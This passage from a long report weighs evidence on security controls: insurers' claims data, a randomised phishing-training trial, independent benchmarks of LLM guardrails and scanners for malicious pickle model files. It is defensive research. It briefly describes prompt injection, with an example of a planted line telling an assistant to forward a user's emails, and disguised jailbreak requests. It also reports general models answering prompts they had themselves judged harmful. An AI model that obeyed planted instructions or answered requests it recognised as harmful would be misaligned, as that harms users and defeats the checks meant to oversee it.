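| Did not buy it | 100 | 300 | 5 + 45 = 50 | 12.5% |

The useless tool gets a signal strength of 1.5, about the same as several real controls in Marsh McLennan's list. Comparing only firms of the same kind would give the correct value of 1, but a questionnaire may not reveal which firms are careful. Marsh McLennan also analysed each control separately, so its figures cannot show how much of a control's signal came from the same firms' other controls.

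Woods and Seymour's *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (2024), a review of studies that link security controls to real outcomes, cites research on victims of ransomware, which locks a firm's files until it pays. Of the victims with multi-factor authentication (MFA), 69% paid, compared with 81% of those without it. MFA does not restore locked files, so Woods and Seymour suggested that firms with MFA were better run in general and could recover more easily.

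Company size can have the opposite effect. At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026*, which analyses the insurer's own claims, shows that firms with revenues of $100 million to $500 million made claims 6.7 times as often in 2025 as firms with revenues below $25 million. If large firms also adopt more controls, a control that works could have a signal below 1, which might explain the two low scores for MFA.

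Firms also describe their own controls, and may overstate them to get insured. Suppose a control cuts the incident rate from 12% to 6%, but a third of the firms that claim to have it don't. The firms claiming to have it would then have an 8% incident rate, and the signal strength would fall from 2 (12/6) to 1.5 (12/8).

Dingchen Ning studied a large American broker's records and found that firms' own answers predicted which applicants got cover in 2021 and 2022, while security scores from outside companies did not (summarised by the insurance industry's Geneva Association, 2026). Insurers may have become stricter since. Diana Kelley, security chief at the AI security company Noma Security, told Security Magazine that they had moved towards evidence-based checks.

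Insurers' requirements also affect which firms have each control. The Geneva Association cites a survey by the security vendor Delinea in which 96% of companies had bought at least one security product before an insurer approved them. It also reports that the insurer Allianz turned away an airport whose weaknesses included a lack of MFA for remote access. A firm insured without a required control may have persuaded the insurer with other strengths, which would make the missing control look less useful than it is.

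### Partial deployment and popular products

Most firms now have multi-factor authentication (MFA), so having it no longer sets a firm apart. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* puts adoption at 90% to 100%, citing the 2025 update of Marsh's study. How firms use MFA still matters. Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports that a breach was 9% less likely at firms whose MFA resists phishing than at firms with weaker kinds. NetDiligence (2026), which convenes a board of ransomware investigators, warns that attackers routinely get around codes sent by text message or email.

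The update found a similar pattern for endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that watches for attacks on individual computers and can stop them. Each 25-percentage-point increase in the share of computers covered was associated with a 10% lower chance of a breach. If those reductions compound, a firm with EDR on all its computers is about 27% less likely to be breached than a firm with EDR on a quarter of them, but an adoption survey would count both as users. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) adds that firms did better when they set EDR to block attacks.

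EDR alone failed to protect many victims of Akira, a ransomware group behind more than 40% of At-Bay's ransomware claims in 2025. About 60% of Akira's victims had a leading EDR product. As with infected antivirus users, we can't tell from that share alone whether the product helped. But every victim that avoided full encryption of its files also had specialists monitoring its EDR around the clock. That fits the timing of the attacks, two-thirds of which came at night or at weekends.

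At-Bay's *6 Key Findings from the 2025 InsurSec Rankings Report* covers a group of Akira ransomware cases in which 91% of victims suffered full encryption. The other 9% all had security monitoring, which At-Bay sells. The report omits the most useful number, which is how many of the fully encrypted victims also had monitoring. Out of every 91, it might be five or fifty. Claims data could also understate the benefit of monitoring, because a firm whose monitors stopped an attack early may never have filed a claim.

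Firms that used some popular products made more insurance claims. A virtual private network (VPN) lets employees connect securely to their company's network from elsewhere. At-Bay found that firms with a Cisco or Citrix VPN were 6.8 times as likely to suffer ransomware as firms with no detectable VPN. Firms with other VPNs run on their own equipment were 3.7 times as likely, so Cisco and Citrix users had about 1.8 times the risk of these firms. Comparing VPN users with each other is fairer, because firms without a VPN may be smaller or have less for an intruder to reach. But firms add security products to other technology that can create very different problems, as At-Bay's Tyra pointed out in *Ranking Email Security Solutions*.

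How effective email filters appear depends on which harm researchers count. Email claims among users of these products rose 53% in 2024, and the insurer At-Bay took this as a sign that the filters were becoming less effective. But the same rise would occur if filters kept stopping the same share of a growing number of attacks. In 2025, none of At-Bay's ransomware claims began with an email, which it credited partly to better filters, but 82% of its financial fraud claims did. Fraudulent emails often contain only a request to pay an invoice, with no link or attachment for a filter to detect.

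The insurer Coalition argues in *5 Essential Insights From Our 2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) that more tools and spending aren't making businesses safer, because incidents are twice as likely as they were five years ago. This doesn't follow without a comparison group, since incidents might have tripled if firms had spent less. Coalition uses the claim to promote its own service.

### Eighteen studies and no randomised trial

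Woods and Seymour found only 18 studies that used data from real systems facing real attackers and measured an outcome that mattered to the whole organisation. Eleven came from industry and seven from universities, and none was a randomised trial.

Reducing the attack surface, which means closing unneeded ways into a system through measures such as hardening, ranked as the most effective control. Fast patching ranked second. Marsh was a partner in at least three of the studies, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between three separate sets of claims would be.

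A Microsoft study found that MFA cut the risk to individual accounts by 99%, but in Marsh McLennan's study of whole firms it had the weakest effect of the controls. To explain the difference, Woods and Seymour suggested that firms may apply MFA inconsistently, or that Marsh's clients face more capable attackers. They concluded that how a firm implements a control seems to matter more than whether it has one.

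Hardly any of the evidence could help a buyer choose between products. The reviewers contrasted this with Covid vaccines, whose makers could report comparable figures for how much each reduced the risk of disease. They also warned that researchers study what they can easily measure, often by scanning a company's systems from outside, so controls that operate inside a company get less attention.

Much of the evidence comes from companies with something to sell. Woods and Seymour were somewhat reassured that the two best-supported controls are mostly routines an IT team can follow using free public guidance.

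### The phishing-training trial

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets a security control, so careful people are about equally common in each group. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyses such a trial of phishing training, a control that nearly nine in ten firms in Marsh McLennan's data used. Phishing emails trick people into clicking harmful links or giving away passwords. To train their staff, many employers send harmless imitations and give a short lesson to anyone who clicks.

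The trial covered 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system, who received simulated phishing emails in eight monthly rounds in 2023. The organisation randomly assigned the employees to five groups of roughly 3,950. In four groups, those who clicked on a link saw either a page of advice or an interactive exercise, with content that was either general or about the email that had fooled them. Those in the fifth group saw an ordinary error page. This group served as the untrained comparison that the Montreal antivirus trial lacked.

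On average across the ten emails, about 13.8% of untrained staff and 12.0% of trained staff clicked, a difference of 1.7 percentage points before rounding. After adjustment for factors such as which email people received, training reduced the odds of a click by 9.5% (95% confidence interval 5% to 14%). Training therefore probably had a real but small benefit.

The choice of email affected click rates far more than training did. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about holiday policy. If an employer without a comparison group sent the holiday email in January and the password email in June, it could wrongly credit training with the large drop in clicks.

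Training had little chance to help many employees. About 44% never clicked in the eight months and so never saw a lesson. Those who did see lessons spent ten seconds or less on more than half of them, and completed only 24%. In earlier laboratory studies, which mostly favoured training, volunteers often spent several minutes on the material.

Employees who had completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who had received one but never finished. Completion was not randomised, so this comparison has the same weakness as the insurance data. Ho and colleagues argued that conscientiousness alone could not explain the result, because people who finished the static lessons did no better than those who didn't. That is reasonable, but people who finish an interactive lesson's quiz may differ from people who click a button at the bottom of a static page.

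The hospital's separate annual security course provides weaker evidence. Staff who had taken it recently clicked about as often as those who had taken it long before. But all staff had to take the course, so the result could mean either that the course had no effect or that its effect lasted.

Two earlier randomised trials also gave little support to phishing training. Lain and colleagues followed 14,000 employees for 15 months and found that trained employees clicked on phishing emails more often than untrained ones. Caputo and colleagues found no significant difference. In a later, smaller study, Lain and colleagues found that training helped slightly, but no more than an email warning of consequences for future failures.

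### Replies in defence of training

UC San Diego Health's security chief, Scott Currie, still relies on training alongside technology. HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025) reports that the organisation receives about 30 million emails a month, and that roughly 15,000 potentially malicious ones could get through even if its defences were 99.9% successful. If staff responded to these as they did to the trial's emails, training would prevent about 255 clicks a month. That could justify a short lesson, but about 1,800 clicks would remain, and one click may be enough for an attack to succeed.

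Marsh's 2025 update supports training more strongly, ranking it fourth among the controls associated with fewer breaches. Help Net Security reports that up-to-date content and realistic exercises mattered more than the number of sessions. Such courses may well work better than those in the trial, but firms that keep their courses up to date probably maintain their other defences well too, which could also explain their fewer breaches.

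In Marsh McLennan's terms, the trial's result is a signal strength of about 1.15 (13.8% divided by 12.0%), compared with 1.76 for simulated phishing in the insurance data. Confounding could explain the gap, although the trial measured clicks and the insurance data measured incidents. Training might also prevent incidents without reducing clicks, for example by leading staff to report suspicious emails sooner.

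The trial tested brief lessons from one supplier at one hospital system. It doesn't show whether a longer course during work hours would help, or whether training can stop an accountant from paying a false invoice with no link. HR Dive reported that the researchers favoured technical protections, including two-factor authentication and password managers that work only on the correct website. These can protect employees even if they click a malicious link.

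### What a trial of an AI guardrail would need

A comparable trial of an AI guardrail could take several thousand applications, such as customer-service chatbots, and switch the guardrail on for a random half. Researchers would count each application in its assigned group even if its owner later switched the guardrail off. The result would measure field effectiveness, including any protection lost because owners found the guardrail annoying and switched it off.

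Randomising whole applications would work better than randomising single conversations, because a blocked attacker could start a new conversation and might get one without the guardrail. Attackers could still move to unprotected applications, which would make the guardrail look more effective than it is. To detect this, researchers could protect 20% of applications in some industries and 80% in others, then check whether unprotected applications suffered more attacks where protection was common.

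The researchers and the guardrail's maker would also have to agree in advance on the harm to count, such as a confirmed leak of a customer's data. The count shouldn't depend on the guardrail's alerts, since protected applications would then seem to have more incidents only because more were detected. Reviewers who don't know which applications had the guardrail could judge each suspected leak. Wrongly blocked requests should also be counted.

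Serious harms may be too rare for a small trial to show whether a tool reduces them. Ho and colleagues calculated that they needed 2,095 people per group for a 90% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points. If 1% of applications leaked data each year and a guardrail halved that rate, a trial would need about 6,250 applications per group for the same chance of detecting the difference. If the guardrail halved a harm that affected 10% of applications, about 580 per group would be enough. Researchers may therefore prefer to count a common, minor failure, such as a reply that breaks the company's rules, but they would then need separate evidence that fewer minor failures mean fewer serious ones.

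## Guardrails for language models: what independent tests found

Guardrails come in two main kinds. One is a specialised classifier, a fairly small model trained on many examples of harmful and harmless text to label new text as one or the other. The other is a general model, like those behind ordinary chatbots, with a short instruction to answer 1 if a message is harmful and 0 if it isn't. Specialised classifiers are usually faster, and a company can run many of them on its own hardware. A general model has learned from far more text, which might help it recognise a harmful request unlike any in a classifier's training examples.

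Makers build guardrails for three main jobs. Content moderation catches plainly harmful requests and replies. Jailbreak detection catches harmful requests that users disguise to get past a model's safety training. Prompt-injection detection catches instructions someone has planted in text for a model to read, such as a line on a web page telling an assistant to forward its user's emails. A tool can do one of these jobs well and another badly, which explains much of the disagreement between tests.

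### BELLS and the five prominent products

Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, compared five specialised products with six general models. They chose the products partly for their prominence in the market, so the comparison tests whether well-known guardrails work. One product, Lakera Guard, is a commercial service, and the other four are open-source tools from Nvidia, Meta, Protect AI and WhyLabs. The benchmark, BELLS, contained 990 direct prompts, split equally among harmful, borderline and harmless, and more than 5,000 disguised prompts.

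The BELLS score combines three rates:

score = ¼ × (detection rate on direct requests) + ¼ × (detection rate on disguised requests) + ½ × (1 − false-positive rate)

A filter that flags nothing scores 0.5, and so does one that flags everything. These are the results for the five products and for the best and worst of the general models:

| System | Direct harmful requests detected | Disguised harmful requests detected | Harmless requests flagged | Score |
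|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (general) | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% | 0.926 |
| Mistral Large (general) | 87.0% | 64.4% | 10.6% | 0.825 |
| NeMo (Nvidia) | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% | 0.820 |
| Lakera Guard | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% | 0.810 |
| LLM Guard (Protect AI) | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% | 0.700 |
| LangKit (WhyLabs) | 23.6% | 54.9% | 6.3% | 0.665 |
| Prompt Guard (Meta) | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% | 0.646 |

(The paper's own table appears to have the headings of the two detection columns the wrong way round. Its breakdown of direct requests by type of harm, in which LLM Guard never exceeds 3.3%, fits the order given here. The scores are the same either way.)

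All five products ranked below all six general models. Mariaccia and colleagues concluded that general ability matters more for this task than specialised training. But NeMo scored within 0.005 of Mistral Large, a gap far smaller than the margin of error on either score. NeMo also ran on a general model, the older GPT-3.5, with an elaborate instruction, so its score is hardly evidence about specialised training. GPT-4 may also have had a slight advantage, because the researchers used it to label the prompts before people checked the labels.

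A stronger objection is that LLM Guard and Prompt Guard focus on jailbreaks, so they shouldn't be marked down for missing direct requests. On disguised requests alone, LLM Guard did better than two of the general models, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3 (60.5%). The researchers replied that real misuse takes many forms, and that testing products outside their niche encourages makers to be clear about what their products cover.

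A company that relies on LLM Guard alone needs to know that the tool would miss nearly every plain request for something dangerous, but those misses don't show that it is bad at the job it was designed for. Even the 79.9% score needs careful interpretation, because it left out disguised harmless requests, which LLM Guard and Prompt Guard often flagged too.

The study also gives a reason to use a separate guardrail. When the researchers asked general models both to classify harmful prompts and to answer them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of the prompts it had correctly classified as harmful, and Mistral Large answered more than half. A second check, even one using the same model, could have stopped many of these replies.

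### BELLS-O: each tool on its own job

In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) tested 33 systems from 17 developers. They addressed the main objection to the earlier benchmark by testing each specialised tool only on its main job, except Lakera Guard, which they also tested on moderation. None of the three researchers works for a guardrail vendor, and the UK's AI Security Institute gave the project a grant.

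For moderation of prompts, they used 1,100 harmful prompts, 100 in each of 11 categories, and 300 harmless ones. They repeated the test five times. These are some of the results:

| System | Kind | Harmful prompts detected | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B (Alibaba) | Specialised | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | General | 93.5% | 0.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B (IBM) | Specialised | 93.1% | 0.3% |
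| Ministral 3B (Mistral) | General | 92.9% | 1.7% |
| WildGuard (Allen AI) | Specialised | 92.5% | 0.3% |
| Lakera Guard | Specialised | 89.6% | 20.3% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | General | 89.5% | 0.3% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B (Nvidia) | Specialised | 87.6% | 0.1% |
| Omni-moderation (OpenAI) | Specialised | 74.1% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | General | 74.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B (Meta) | Specialised | 70.4% | 2.0% |
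| ShieldGemma 2B (Google) | Specialised | 18.3% | 0.0% |

The best specialised tools now matched the best general models, and the typical specialised tool was about five times as fast. Results for chatbot replies were similar. Qwen3Guard detected 95.8% of the harmful replies and GPT-5.2 detected 95.4%, both without false positives. So the earlier conclusion about general ability doesn't hold for moderation. The results probably differ mainly because BELLS had tested a different set of tools, several of which did other jobs.

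The table also shows that the label "specialised guardrail" is a poor guide to quality. Detection rates among these tools ran from 18.3% to 94.9%, a much wider range than among the general models.

Qwen3Guard labels text safe, controversial or unsafe, and its detection rate of 94.9%, the best in the test, counts "controversial" as harmful. If a customer blocks only "unsafe" text, the rate falls to 82.3%. The stricter setting produced no false positives, but the test left out borderline prompts, which are the most likely to be labelled "controversial". On a real service, that setting would probably block more legitimate questions.

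How accurately a general model classifies prompts depends on the instruction it gets. Waibl and colleagues gave all the general models the same short instruction. In a preliminary run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified 74.5% of prompts correctly with that instruction and 84.5% with either of two longer ones. GPT-5.2 did worse with the longer instructions, falling from 93.9% to 86.1% with one and 89.8% with the other. A buyer who chooses the same model as a competitor but writes a different instruction may get quite different protection.

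### Strengths that an overall score hides

The best guardrail also depends on which harms matter to the buyer. In the moderation test, GPT-5.2 detected 94.8% of prompts about manipulation, such as scams and phishing, but only 66.6% of those about self-harm. OpenAI's free moderation service detected 38.0% of the manipulation prompts and 87.4% of the self-harm prompts. A bank would probably prefer GPT-5.2, but a counselling service would probably prefer the free service, even though GPT-5.2 scored higher overall. Each category has only 100 prompts, so the rates are uncertain by up to about nine points either way, but the differences between the two products are much larger. As with antivirus products, one customer's good experience is therefore weak evidence for another who worries about different harms.

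Test results also go out of date. Lakera Guard flagged 20.3% of harmless prompts, up from 16.0% about six months earlier, and its detection rate for harmful replies rose by 7.8 percentage points. The researchers thought a vendor update was the most likely cause. Cloud customers may receive such an update automatically, and earlier test results would then apply to a version that is no longer running.

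The way testers create prompts can also favour particular products. In the first run of BELLS-O, Ministral 3B detected about 97% of harmful prompts and led by a wide margin. The researchers became suspicious because another Mistral model had written some of the prompts. After they had a different model rephrase those prompts, Ministral's detection rate dropped to 94%, while the other systems' rates hardly changed. Ministral had probably been responding to the other Mistral model's writing style as well as to the harmful content.

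### Disguised requests and planted instructions

The results for jailbreaks were much worse for specialised tools. Lakera Guard detected 95.3% of disguised harmful requests, the highest rate of any system, but it also flagged 81.9% of harmless requests in similar disguises. The following table gives rates for four dedicated detectors and three general models, rounded to whole percentages:

| System | Disguised harmful requests detected | Disguised harmless requests flagged | Planted instructions detected | Harmless text flagged in that test |
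|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | 95% | 82% | 96% | 14% |
| PIGuard | 73% | 59% | 92% | under 1% |
| LLM Guard | 63% | 50% | 63% | under 1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 52% | 31% | 58% | under 1% |
| GPT-5.2 (general) | 91% | 16% | 66% | 2% |
| gpt-oss-120b (general) | 88% | 15% | 69% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (general) | 78% | 14% | 46% | under 1% |

The dedicated detectors seem to react more to the disguise than to the request inside it. LLM Guard flagged none of the ordinary harmless prompts in BELLS but half of the disguised harmless ones here, which makes its 79.9% in the earlier test less impressive.

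Whether 81.9% is a serious fault depends on what the buyer wants. Waibl and colleagues counted disguised harmless requests as harmless, so flagging one counted as an error. A company might reasonably decide that its chatbot should refuse anyone who tries to trick it, whatever they ask for, and would then consider many of these alarms correct. But people who write long or unusual prompts for innocent reasons could be refused too. For ordinary users, the moderation test is a better guide. Lakera Guard flagged 20.3% of plain harmless prompts in that test, which is still very high.

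The 81.9% is also an average over three sets of prompts. Lakera Guard flagged 53.6% of the harmless prompts in one set and about 96% in each of the other two. All 836 harmless prompts in one of those two sets are disguised versions of the same sentence, so they are closer to one repeated test than to 836 separate ones. All the jailbreak results come from a single run.

Newer or larger general models mostly raised fewer false alarms, but they rarely detected more attacks. GPT-5.4 flagged 12.5% of disguised harmless requests, compared with 15.9% for the older GPT-5.2, but it also detected fewer attacks (86.4% compared with 90.5%). A company that upgrades to a newer model could therefore get a less sensitive guardrail. For one of the nine groups of disguises in the researchers' own set, 17 of 19 systems detected fewer than half of the harmful requests.

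Two dedicated detectors caught more prompt injections than any general model. PIGuard, which is openly available, detected 92.1% of planted instructions and flagged only 0.3% of harmless text. Lakera Guard detected 95.6% but flagged much more harmless text. The best general model detected 69.2%.

That lead may be smaller than it looks, because the researchers asked the general models whether a text was harmful, and a planted instruction can be harmless in itself. Most of the difference comes from one of the two sets of prompts, which had many such instructions. On that set PIGuard detected 85.2% and the best general model 50.0%, while on the other they detected 99.0% and 96.0%. The general models might do considerably better if they were asked to look for planted instructions. Neither set tested an agent at work, so the results are only weak evidence of how well monitors supervise agents.

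### Why most alarms can be false

Harmful prompts are rare on most services, so a guardrail with a 1.7% false-positive rate can flag many more harmless prompts than harmful ones. Suppose a chatbot receives one million prompts, 1,000 of them harmful, and its guardrail has the rates that Ministral 3B achieved on prompts: 92.9% detection and 1.7% false positives. The guardrail would flag 929 harmful prompts and about 17,000 harmless ones.

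| | Prompts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,000 | 929 |
| Harmless | 999,000 | about 17,000 |

The guardrail flags 92.9% of harmful prompts and 1.7% of harmless ones, so an alarm is about 55 times as likely for a harmful prompt as for a harmless one. That is strong evidence, but if only one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, only about 5% of the alarms are real. If one prompt in ten were harmful, as might happen on a service under attack, about 86% of its alarms would be real.

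If the guardrail refuses every request that sets off an alarm, about 17,000 harmless prompts get a puzzling refusal, and some users will complain. If an employee instead spends one minute checking each alarm, the work takes about 300 hours. Either way, the company has a reason to loosen the guardrail or switch it off, as many owners of web application firewalls did.

Lakera Guard's false positive rate of 20.3% would produce about 203,000 false alarms per million prompts. Waibl and colleagues note that a tool with no false positives on 300 harmless prompts could still have an actual false positive rate of up to 1.3%. At that rate, Qwen3Guard would raise about 13,000 false alarms per million prompts, and only 7% of its alarms would be real.

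In this example, the false-positive rate would have to be below about 0.09% for half of all alarms to be real. By the same statistical method, a tester would need around 4,100 harmless prompts with no false alarms to establish that. Collecting harmless prompts takes little effort, so larger tests of this kind would be an easy improvement. The tests should include borderline questions, since real users ask them.

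### Published prompts and new ones

Most benchmarks of open guard models reuse prompts that have been public for years. GuardBench, from researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, combines 40 datasets, five of them new. IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports that IBM's Granite Guardian models took six of the top ten places in 2025, with the best scoring 86%. Models from Nvidia and Meta took the other four, scoring between 76% and 82%. The benchmark is independent, but this account of the results comes from IBM.

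*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* pools four existing datasets into 79,331 samples and compares 14 models. A 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen Guard detected the most unsafe content, 84%. Larger models, including Llama Guard 12B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard 20B, missed up to 75%. Yet gpt-oss-safeguard detected 89.0% of harmful prompts in BELLS-O. The difference may be partly due to what each test counts as harmful. The larger benchmark includes profanity, which BELLS-O doesn't list as a category, and a guardrail that lets swearing through may be working as its maker intended. A similar argument arose over browser toolbars in the Montreal antivirus trial.

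Another problem is that a guard model's maker may have trained it on public test prompts, deliberately or by accident. The model could then score well on them without having learned much about harm. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) checked for this by testing ten open guard models on 1,300 published prompts and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard 8B classified 91.0% of the published prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. All nine models with a reported comparison did worse on the new prompts.

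These falls are partly an effect of the mix. About 38% of the published prompts were harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones, and most guard models handle harmless prompts well. The totals in Young's paper allow a rough estimate of detection rates on harmful prompts alone:

| Model | Correct on published prompts | Correct on new prompts | Harmful published prompts detected | Harmful new prompts detected |
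|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | about 90% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | about 84% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | about 82% | 43–50% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | about 22% | 19–27% |

The ranges allow for any number of correct answers on the ten harmless new prompts. Llama Guard 3's apparent fall of 26 points almost disappears, because it detected few harmful prompts, whether new or not. The three strongest models did detect far fewer of the new harmful prompts.

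That still doesn't show that they had memorised the published prompts. The new prompts were also subtler, and Young wrote them with attack styles in mind that seemed likely to succeed. One example, which many people would call harmless, asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving away access). Young acknowledges that such differences could explain the gap and that contamination of the training data remains unproven.

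BELLS-O is a useful check because 300 of its harmful prompts were handwritten for the benchmark and 420 came from existing datasets. All 24 systems detected a larger share of the borrowed prompts, though one did so by only 0.1 points. Qwen3Guard 8B detected 97.9% of the borrowed prompts and 91.0% of the handwritten ones, a fall of 7 points instead of nearly 60. Llama Guard 4's detection rate fell 29 points, from 80.6% to 52.0%.

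General models also did worse on the handwritten prompts, so those prompts may have been harder. The two sets also covered somewhat different harms. The safest reading is that scores on published prompts are usually too high, by an amount that varies a lot between products. A buyer can find out how much by testing a product on a few hundred prompts they have written themselves and kept private.

### Do people download the better models?

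*Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, 2025) directly tested whether popularity is a sign of quality. It compared download counts with performance for 500 sentiment models, which sort text into positive, negative and neutral. The counts are published by Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Sentiment models are a reasonable stand-in for specialised guardrails, which also sort text into a few categories.

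The researchers tested the models on tweets, product reviews and financial news, and separated easy examples from hard ones. The rank correlation between downloads and performance ranged from 0.09 to 0.27. Under standard statistical assumptions, the more downloaded of two randomly chosen models would perform better between 53% and 59% of the time. When the researchers trained each model further on the same kind of text before testing it, the correlation became slightly negative for the easy examples but stayed positive for the hard ones.

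Another test used 1,000 Reddit comments that were not in any model's training data. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the models averaged 0.41 on these comments, while the scores developers had reported for their own models averaged 0.74. The correlation between scores on the comments and downloads was again 0.27.

Download rank was much more closely correlated with the completeness of a model's description, at 0.62. People may choose models that are easy to understand, or developers may write fuller descriptions for models that are already popular. Complete descriptions were only weakly associated with good performance.

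A much larger study, *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), points the same way. It examined 66,909 models of many kinds and found that the popular ones had longer descriptions, more code examples and more links. Given one popular and one unpopular model, a program using features like these, without any measurement of how well the models worked, would rank the popular one higher about 86% of the time. Quality may still matter, since a team that builds a good model may also describe it well.

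The sentiment study probably understates how sensibly people choose models. One of its main examples of undeserved popularity is german-sentiment-bert, which ranked 12th for downloads and 266th for performance on easy tweets. The tweets were in English, and people who need a German model were right to download it. The top 100 models also accounted for more than 99.99% of downloads, leaving the other 400 with so few that their order is partly noise. The correlation might be higher among models that many people use for the same purpose.

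The evidence on guardrails is much thinner. IBM's account of GuardBench cites nearly 36,000 combined Hugging Face downloads of its three top-ranked models as a sign of public approval. Without download counts for rival guardrails over the same period, the figure can't show whether users prefer better guardrails.

One of those three models, Granite Guardian 3.2 5B, came third on GuardBench but did badly in another test. Young found that it classified only 55.5% of prompts correctly, ranking it seventh out of ten. In 11.1% of its responses, it answered the prompt instead of classifying it, and so sometimes produced the harmful content it was supposed to catch. However, it let through only 12.5% of harmful prompts. It correctly flagged about 50%, and for most of the rest it presumably gave no readable verdict. A company that blocks messages when the guardrail gives no clear answer would therefore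 get much better protection from this model than one that lets them pass.

A proper comparison would need download counts for many guardrails from the same day, and their detection and false-positive rates from one test. Even with that data, the 12 open moderation guardrails in BELLS-O could reveal only a strong relationship, because with 12 products a rank correlation has to reach about 0.6 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. A correlation of 0.27, as in the sentiment study, would be indistinguishable from zero. Age would also distort the result, because software that nobody has updated may keep downloading an old model.

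Buyers also go by the maker's name, but it was a poor guide to quality in BELLS-O. Google's ShieldGemma 2B detected 18.3% of harmful prompts, Microsoft's service 52.9% in a single run, and Meta's Llama Guard 4 70.4%, while WildGuard, from the research institute Allen AI, detected 92.5%. Lesser-known makers are not necessarily better, since the tools from Alibaba and IBM, which are also large companies, were among the best. Newer versions are not necessarily better either. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), from the makers of a competing guardrail, gives Llama Guard 4 a lower score on ordinary prompts than the smaller Llama Guard 3 8B.

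Some of these low scores may reflect how testers ran the tools. In Young's tests, ShieldGemma 2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% depending on the wording of the instruction around each prompt, while Qwen3Guard's varied by only one percentage point. Someone who runs ShieldGemma with the wrong wording could get much less protection than another user, but its download count would include both equally.

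## Scanners for AI models and agent add-ons

To run an open guard model, or any other open model, a company has to download a file. Some model files can run commands on the computer that opens them, so companies use scanners to check the files before loading them.

A model consists mostly of numbers, called weights. Developers have long saved them with pickle, a format built into the programming language Python. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that a pickle file is a series of instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and Python carries them out when someone loads the file. The instructions can call almost any Python function. A harmless file might call one to arrange the weights into tables, but an attacker could write a file that sends the user's passwords to a stranger.

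Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face released in 2022, stores only the weights, with no instructions to run. This removes one danger, although somebody could still have trained the model to misbehave. Pickle remains common. Kellas and colleagues found it in about 45% of popular Hugging Face repositories (the pages where developers keep a model's files) in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found it in only 9.3% of popular repositories created in the year to June 2026, which suggests that newer projects are moving away from it.

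A typical scanner reads the instructions in a pickle file without running them and lists the functions they would call. It checks these against a list of risky functions, a list of safe ones, or both to decide whether to flag the file. But harmless and malicious files can use the same function. Many image-recognition model files use getattr, which looks up part of an object by name, to rebuild the model, and an attacker could use it too. A scanner that checks only function names has to flag both uses or neither.

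### Hugging Face's scans and badges

Hugging Face checks the files in its public repositories with its own system and with Guardian, a scanner from the security company Protect AI. Another security company scans models on the site, according to JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models*.

Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that by 1 April 2025 Guardian had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. These numbers measure activity. The scan count would be the same if Guardian had approved every file, and the update gives neither a detection rate nor a false-positive rate.

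A later study, *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026), found 41 malicious models among 105,000 uploaded to Hugging Face in the spring of 2026. As a rough estimate, 1.41 million repositories would contain about 550 malicious models at that rate, so about 99% of the 51,700 flagged models would not be malicious. Even if malicious models were five times as common, about 95% of the flagged models would not be malicious. Protect AI might not call these false alarms, because Guardian deliberately flags files that can run code, whatever their authors intended. That policy is defensible, but a user who sees the flag still has to find out whether the file is malicious.

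Hugging Face shows users the most severe label that any of its scanners gave each file. Qin and colleagues looked at 8,859 pickle files with labels in popular new repositories, of which 5,840 were marked "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". They inspected all 21 "unsafe" files and found them harmless. Most were image-recognition models that used getattr.

This doesn't show that the "unsafe" label is always wrong. Hugging Face takes down malicious models that people report, so few would last long enough to become popular. The researchers also didn't inspect the "safe" files, so nobody knows how many of those were dangerous.

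A "safe" label can also appear when no scanner could check the file. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that Hugging Face gave this label to dangerous test files in a format that none of its scanners supported. In March 2026, Ali and Case found a model that would have given an outsider control of the user's computer. People had downloaded it 108 times in three days, and none of the platform's scanners had flagged it.

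### Independent tests of model scanners

Kellas and colleagues collected 252 harmless and 84 malicious pickle files, on which Ali and Case later ran four scanners. Qin and colleagues added more files, for a total of 959 harmless and 92 malicious ones, and tested three of the same scanners. Their rates leave out files that a scanner failed to read:

| Scanner | Malicious files detected (Ali and Case) | Harmless files flagged (Ali and Case) | Malicious files detected (Qin and colleagues) | Harmless files flagged (Qin and colleagues) | Files it failed to read (Qin and colleagues) |
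|---|---|---|---|---|---|
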